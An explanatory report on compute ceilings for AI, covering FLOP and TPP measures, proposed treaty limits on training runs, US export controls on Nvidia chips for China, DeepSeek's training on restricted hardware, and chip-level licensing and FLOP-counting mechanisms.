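# Compute ceilings tied to compliance: how they would limit AI model size, training time and deployment, and whether they can be enforced

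## What a compute ceiling is and how it is measured

A compute ceiling is an upper limit on the computing power ("compute") that a company, laboratory or state may use to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Compute is a candidate for limits because today's most capable systems need enormous amounts of it, and because a regulator can count it before a system exists, whereas the system's abilities can be observed only afterwards. Some ceilings are flat prohibitions, while others are compliance-linked, which means that the holder may obtain, keep or expand its capacity only while it meets stated conditions, such as reporting what it trains or showing that its safeguards work.

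The best-known proposals for a ceiling on AI training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, and no state appears to have enacted such a ceiling.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with an input (such as a question) to produce an output (such as an answer). Training means setting those numbers. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with pre-training on a very large body of text or images, then adapt the model to particular tasks in post-training. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company.

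Both activities consist mostly of multiplying and adding. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²⁵ is ten times as much. The speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The usual notation makes it easy to confuse a limit on the total with a limit on the rate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, writes the total as FLOP and the rate as FLOPS.

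An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many of these operations at once. The common yardstick is the H100, from the American company Nvidia, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. An "H100-equivalent" is whatever amount of other hardware supplies the same speed. A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. How large a run a cluster can complete is then a matter of multiplication:

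total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

Sixteen H100 chips have a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks). This assumes the chips run at their full rated speed throughout, which does not happen in practice. At half that speed, the run would take four years.

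### Total processing performance

A speed in FLOP/s means little until one knows how long the numbers are. A chip can work with numbers of 16 binary digits (bits) or of 8, and it gets through the shorter ones faster, at some cost in precision. US export controls therefore rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by length. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, give the formula as

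TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-accumulate steps that the chip performs each second, in trillions. Each step comprises one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. The count leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut by which a chip skips multiplications by zero, and which manufacturers often include in the speeds they advertise.

For the H100, 494.5 trillion steps a second make 989 trillion operations, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs roughly twice as fast, so the product hardly changes. That is the attraction of the measure: a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in another format. (Readers of the draft treaty may stumble over a coincidence here. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, so the same figure turns up there with a second meaning.)

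TPP measures only arithmetic performance. A chip with a high rating may still sit idle if it reads data from memory too slowly (its memory bandwidth) or exchanges data with other chips too slowly (its interconnect bandwidth). Al Ramiah and colleagues consider using such properties to trigger a limit but decide against it, because they are complex and vary too much between systems to give a clear threshold. Scher and colleagues also treat operations per second as the most important measure, but add a memory limit to their definition of a large cluster.

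### Where the limit can sit

A compute limit can apply to a training run, a cluster, a chip or a company's budget, and each option leaves something else unlimited.

A ceiling on total FLOP per training run limits how much arithmetic may go into one model. The developer may still train any number of models under the ceiling, spend any length of time on each, serve them to any number of customers, and improve its methods to get more out of each FLOP. Such a ceiling also needs a rule for what counts toward the total. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. They count operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't gain extra allowance by switching to a number format with fewer bits.

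Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, uses a broader measure in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. For a distilled model, meaning one trained on the outputs of a larger model, the total therefore includes the larger model's training. Trial models that people examined and discarded do not count, so a company could run many experiments without using up its allowance.

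A ceiling on FLOP/s per cluster limits how fast a cluster can compute but not how long it can run, so a slow cluster can still reach any total given enough time. Scher and colleagues use such a ceiling to back up their limit on training runs. Outside monitored facilities, they would allow no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because they reason that an illegal run on so little hardware would be infeasibly slow. They count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in separate machines with more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or work together over a network from any location. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore exceed the limit.

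Aguirre's speed limit uses the same unit but applies to finished systems, not to the size of training clusters. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes capping the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, which restricts how fast the system may run.

A ceiling on chip specification, such as a maximum total processing performance (TPP) for chips sold to a given country, does not limit the number of chips. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, at extra cost for electricity, space and networking. A ceiling on the share of a company's compute used for one purpose, such as a proposal to hold work on more capable models to 15%, does not limit the absolute amount, so a company that doubles its stock of chips can double the compute it uses for that purpose.

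### What ties a ceiling to compliance

Any of these limits can be a plain prohibition, but a compliance-linked ceiling adds conditions. The most familiar conditions are those a developer must meet before getting any capacity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets demanding ones for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The state concerned must first report the run to the treaty's technical body and provide all the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must be physically present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft comes close to a flat ban. A developer cannot get permission through good conduct, although the technical body may make exceptions for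 activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The holder may also have to meet conditions to keep its capacity. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe an offline licence, a signed permission that lets a chip perform a fixed number of FLOP. When the chip reaches that number, its owner must apply for another licence, and the authority can refuse if, for instance, the chip has moved to a prohibited country or the owner has links to a barred organisation. Aguirre proposes metering both training and inference in a similar way. If each permission covers only a small amount of computation, the holder needs new ones almost continuously, and the authority can shut down a model by withholding the next one.

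To enforce an ordinary prohibition, the authority must discover a violation and then act on it. When a permission expires, however, the holder loses the capacity unless it applies for renewal and the authority agrees, so the authority's silence is enough to stop the work. This also means that the authority's delays and mistakes harm holders who have done nothing wrong, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approvals could be automatic in normal conditions.

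The remaining possibility is to raise the ceiling once the developer has shown adequate safeguards. The proposals are vaguer about this. Aguirre would let an international agency raise the limit if it judged this safe, and gives "provable safety guarantees" as an example of the standard, which developers are far from being able to supply for present-day models. He would also let the agency lower the limit when better algorithms make a given amount of compute more powerful. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and each member would have a veto. Both plans would change the limit for everyone. A ceiling could also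 be raised conditionally for a single company, giving it a larger allowance than its rivals because it has better safeguards.

### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Several laws set compute thresholds above which a developer takes on duties, such as assessing risks or publishing a safety framework. These are reporting thresholds, in a broad sense of the term, rather than ceilings, because a developer may lawfully exceed them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the count. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

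No law in force appears to forbid domestic training above a set size. Legislators who have written FLOP thresholds into statutes have used them to determine which developers have obligations to the public.

The same number can be a threshold above which an activity must be reported or a ceiling above which it is banned, so the two are easily confused. A rule can also fall between these and require permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates "strict" limits, above which a proposal prohibits the activity, from "regulated" limits, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which give any figures. The other four deal with verification methods and leave the level open.

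### The proposed limits

Three of the four proposals with figures are those of Al Ramiah, Scher and Aguirre. The fourth is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to address the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years.

| Proposal | Limit on total compute | Limit on speed | Lower line, where duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an "initial ceiling" | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster (about 100,000 H100s) | none listed |
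| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for post-training | none for monitored sites | approval for runs above 10²² FLOP; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | licence above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a model in use (about 100,000 H100s) | reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

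The 10²⁵ figure is less certain than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, and their reading carries some authority because Koopmanschap is also an author of the earlier paper. But that paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP, alongside 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the capacity of a cluster, as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. It adds that crossing them would "trigger higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a threshold for closer review than a prohibition.

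The draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without the lower limit, a developer could use another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve the strongest existing model.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, has estimated that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This is one of the largest published estimates for a single model, but developers seldom disclose these figures, and later models may well have used more. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be twice the Grok 4 estimate, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would be one-fiftieth of it, and a ceiling of 10²⁴ would be one five-hundredth. The draft treaty would forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B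 (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), neither of which was at the very front of the field in 2025, though people could keep using existing models.

MIRI argues for so low a figure first because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous system, which it compares to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expects any such treaty to take one to two years to come into effect, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after two years to train a model as capable as one that needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the outset, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took. However, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the limit would apply to far more organisations than the handful that can afford the biggest models.

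One reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that existing law does not treat a run of this size as "frontier", and predicted that regulators would resist. Another thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in roughly a day, might be enough for superintelligence, in which case no enforceable compute limit would be low enough to help. MIRI grants that 100,000 chips on a 10²⁶ FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring.

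Aguirre's higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave an authority with few organisations to watch, because only a few large companies come anywhere near it. But he concedes that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He therefore presents the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on legal liability and safety licensing for systems below it.

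## Chips built to a lower specification

The simplest compute ceiling in use applies to individual chips. Sellers may supply certain buyers only with chips that perform below a set level, and the authority needs to know little about how buyers use them. The United States has limited AI chips for China this way since October 2022. It has rewritten the limit twice, each time changing which chip properties count, and Nvidia has twice designed chips to comply with it.

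### The 2022 limit: A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, set out the first version of the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a total processing performance (TPP), as BIS later named the measure, of at least 4,800. BIS would presume refusal for most applications. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, narrowly met both thresholds, with 600 GB/s and a TPP of 4,992.

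The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing one, and it chose the interconnect. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who used the H800, reports that its links ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. Slowing the links with a software setting would not have been enough, because the rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 kept all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. Its TPP was 15,824, more than three times the figure in the rule, but Nvidia could lawfully sell it in China.

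### The 2023 limit: H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its interconnect speed. This change ended lawful sales of the A800 and H800.

On its own, that change would have invited another way round, since a manufacturer could sell three chips rated at 4,700 in place of one rated at 14,100. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains the change as a response to buyers replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the press release on the new rules,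 describes the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The thresholds for data-centre chips were these:

| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, with refusal presumed for China | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence, with refusal presumed for China | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to allow the sale or demand a licence | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
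| Notice to BIS, on the same terms | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Small, fast chips exceed the density limits. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 avoids every row only if its silicon covers more than about 719 square millimetres, close to the largest size that chip factories normally print, so the manufacturer has to use a large, expensive piece of silicon for a slow product.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the US export limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Nvidia restored its links to 900 GB/s, as the rules no longer limited link speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, then agreed that summer to grant licences.

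The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, so that a foreign subsidiary could not buy chips that its parent could not. Exporters had begun to doubt whether this still applied to the most powerful chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it does in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

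### Which work each limit slows

The table gives the usual published figures for the versions made for large servers. The H200, the subject of the 2026 rule, is an H100 with faster and larger memory.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
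| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |

A limit on arithmetic speed slows training most, because in training a chip processes thousands of words at once and does many multiplications for each number it fetches from memory. A limit on interconnect bandwidth also mainly affects training, but only when a job runs on many chips that must keep exchanging results. A developer can reduce the effect by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they compute. Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model writes its answer one word at a time, because the chip must read the model's parameters again for each step.

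On this reading, the H20 is poor for training but rather good for running models, with faster memory than the H800 it replaced. The 2023 rule set no threshold for memory. That gap has since become more important because of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. This process consists largely of generating text.

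### DeepSeek-V3 on restricted chips

The best-documented case of training under one of these limits is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took a little under two months and used 2.664 million of the 2.788 million total chip-hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost of the full training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

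The report's figures allow an estimate of the total FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections, so

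6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ using a different formula. Some commentators have doubted DeepSeek's account of its training. Its numbers are consistent with each other, since 2,048 H800s running for the stated time would have needed only about 35% of their rated 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip is rated about twice as fast, so they would have needed closer to a sixth of the hardware's capacity. This consistency would not reveal chips or experiments that DeepSeek left out.

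The total is three times the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, and it was reached on chips that the United States had permitted because their links were slower.

Those links shaped DeepSeek's design. Its chips sat in groups of eight, called nodes, with Nvidia's fast links inside each node and a slower network between nodes. The technical report gives speeds of 160 GB/s within a node (apparently the usable speed in one direction) and 50 GB/s between nodes. A mixture-of-experts model puts a heavy load on such a network because its experts are on different chips, and every token has to travel to the ones it needs. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

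DeepSeek responded by limiting each token to experts on at most four nodes. A token crossed the slow network once for each node, then moved over the faster internal links to the right chips. A scheduling method called DualPipe interleaved two streams of work, so that the chips computed on one while sending data for the other. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common practice splits a single multiplication across several chips, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls it inefficient on the H800's reduced links. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

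It is hard to say how much the limit hurt DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model or worse, and infers that export controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from building near-frontier models. The conclusion seems right, but the elevenfold difference is little evidence about the effect of the chips. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its model, which is also between eleven and twelve times DeepSeek's total, so both companies got about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours because its model needed less computation, which would have been true on H100s too. The slower links took up engineering time and perhaps reduced the gain from 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money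 had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### What Chinese laboratories have used since

The H800 stayed in use long after its sale became unlawful. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese search company Baidu, and 512 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, which took three weeks and cost about $530,000. An export limit stops new sales but not the use of chips already delivered, so each tightening takes years to have its full effect.

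DeepSeek's training runs kept growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 49 billion active parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the figure for V3. DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many nodes a token may reach and redesigned how it divides work among chips. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, the model trails the leading American systems by three to six months in reasoning.

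Chinese-made chips are now also used for part of the work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) covers running DeepSeek's models on a system built from Huawei's processors, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training the V4 family on Huawei's Ascend SuperPOD. Neither task is pre-training, which remains the most demanding test of a domestic chip.

### The January 2026 rule

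In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, and the following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy to match. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. This time manufacturers did not have to design a weaker chip to qualify. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X narrowly meets both limits, with a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Exporters must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but BIS sets no limit on it.

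Staying under the two figures only gets an application considered. Unlike the earlier limits, this one is compliance-linked, and the conditions are long:

- The chip was already on commercial sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- The exporter states how many it has shipped to American customers, gives the chip's specifications and explains any change to them since launch.
- The exporter certifies, with supporting data, that American supply is sufficient, that the exports will delay no American order, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
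- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau stays at or below 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States since its launch there.
- No military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction user may receive the chips or have remote access to them, and the exporter must submit the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and describe its physical security.
- The exporter lists all intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.
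- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.
- An independent laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The last condition requires an independent laboratory to confirm the manufacturer's figures, whereas in 2022 BIS took a chip's speed to be the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time. Because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them, before going to China.

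### What became of the sales

The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February 2026, if Beijing agreed. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived. Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to rely less on American technology.

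Some chips did get through later in the year, with several large internet companies each obtaining about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November 2026. The story cites two unnamed people who put the stock waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. It also cites an earlier report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

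On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that she did not say whether the halt was permanent. For most of 2026, then, it was China's limit on imports that held back H200 sales, so the year is poor evidence of how the American conditions would work under full demand.

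### No limit on the number of chips

The main weakness of a per-chip limit is still that a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. An H20 has 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H800. If it achieved the same fraction of its rated speed, 2,048 of them would need a little over a year to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training. About 13,700 would finish in under two months, as the original run did. The buyer would pay for more hardware and nearly four times the electricity, based on reported power ratings of 400 watts for the H20 and 700 watts for the H800. The limit therefore makes training more expensive for a rich company or a state but does not prevent it.

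Buyers will accept lower-specification chips in large numbers. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders worth over $35 billion at list prices for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules.

The lack of a limit on the number of chips matters more when each chip is more powerful. The American licences for the H200 would allow about 750,000 chips in total if all ten or so companies bought their full allowance. Even the 600,000 in Hong Kong have a combined rated speed of 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Linked into one cluster and running at 40% of that speed, they could complete 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed ceilings on a training run, in seven weeks. In practice they would be divided among competing companies, but a limit of 21,000 TPP per chip would not prevent one buyer from assembling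 a very large share.

The American terms restrict quantity through the 50% condition in the 2026 rule and the licences' allowance of 75,000 chips per customer. But the 50% condition is a ratio for one product, so the permitted quantity rises with every H200 that Nvidia sells in the United States. A second eligible product would bring a second allowance. Smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad add to whatever the licences permit.

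## Limits that the chip itself enforces

An export limit takes effect only at the sale. Afterwards the seller can't slow the chip down, and the authority has no control over it if the owner moves or misuses it. Several researchers therefore propose building the ceiling into the chip, so that an authority could tighten, relax or withdraw permission throughout the chip's working life. Functions that report on or restrict a chip's use are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. No AI chip on sale appears to enforce a compute ceiling this way.

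### Licences that run out

The simplest design is the offline licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that needs only new firmware, the low-level code that operates a device's components. It relies on digital signatures. The regulator signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip holds a matching public key, with which it can check a signature but cannot produce one. The process runs as follows:

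1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and is not an older version without the licensing function.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence, a small file that gives the chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number and the number of clock cycles allowed. (A clock cycle is the basic time step of a processor.)
3. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. If no licence passes, it refuses to compute.
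4. If one passes, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the cycles to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The owner can request licences by email or through a website and load them by hand, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days, in which the chip could perform at most 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The meter measures only running time, so it cannot distinguish training from inference, or a chip's share of a large job from a small job run on that chip alone. A regulator could still limit an owner's total compute by rationing licences, with about 1,850 allowing up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the ration would have to cover everything the owner did with the chips.

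If inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could refuse to renew those chips' licences. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner after a refusal but use more memory, because each chip has to record which licences it has used in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory, and six-day licences would use up about 290 serial numbers in five years. Owners might also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

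*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or run at reduced capacity when their licence expires. A design from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed, a seven-week training run would take about 13 years, though the owner could still run small programs and keep the machine in working order.

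Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, because the H100 already seems to have the security features it requires. Better protection would need new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which follows on from the firmware design, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Every block would control a piece of essential circuitry and need its own valid licence, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

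### Full speed only within a fixed group

Another approach is to limit which chips can exchange data quickly, without restricting each chip's arithmetic. Ansari (2026) traces the idea to a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms. Chips in a pre-authorised group, or pod, would communicate with each other at full speed, but with any chip outside the pod at less than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s). By comparison, the network between DeepSeek's nodes ran at 50 GB/s, and even that was slow enough to influence the design of its model.

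The size of the pod then limits how much compute a training run can use in a given time. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a pod of 100 could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and a pod of 1,000 could complete one ten times as large. An authority could raise the ceiling for a particular developer by authorising a larger pod. The limit would restrict inference much less than training, because a few dozen chips can usually hold and run a finished model, and a company can serve more customers by adding pods that do not need to communicate with each other.

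However, developers are learning to train models with much less communication. Start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has shown that the method works as well at the largest scale. Still, Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of fixed groups "increasingly questionable", even though their own plan for a global limit includes them. Ansari says no one has published an analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without harming other scientific computing.

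### A second processor that checks the work

Licences and pods each apply one simple rule, which may be the wrong one in a few years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware whose rules can change, a design usually called flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", and all data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through that processor. The processor could therefore monitor the chip's activity and sign statements about it. If its owner or an authority had set it up that way, it could also block work that broke the rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

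The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties entitled to approve them had signed them, for example five out of seven governments. It could also require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived. The rules could set detailed compute ceilings tied to compliance. One example from Petrie and colleagues is a rule requiring any model trained above a certain FLOP count to include particular safety features.

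A developer could also use the same equipment only to prove what it had done. The processors would combine detailed records from many chips into a short signed claim, such as that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the model's design or the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues now lean towards this use for early versions. Their co-author David Dalrymple originally envisioned chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, without any authority needing to know even their location. The 2025 report concludes that this is probably infeasible at first. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for an automatic test, and inspectors would need to know where untried hardware is so that they could occasionally examine it.

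### Counting FLOP across many chips

A cap on training FLOP is one of the more precise rules such a system might enforce, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how it could work. A company could lie in its ordinary bookkeeping, for example by reporting that 80% of its data centre was serving customers when the whole building was training one model. Counting FLOP on a single chip would not help much either, because a large run uses thousands of chips, each doing a small part of the work.

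The rule instead counts all the computation that could have influenced a result. That includes the operations on the chip that produced it and those on every other chip whose output went into it, back to the start of the job. To make this possible, partial results carry their history with them:

1. Each chip begins with a power cut long enough to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
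2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor adds to the count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its full log, which lists every session that contributed and the FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list a session, it keeps the higher count.

The log has to list sessions separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000. If each message carried only a single sum, B's reply would be marked 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to reach 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total.

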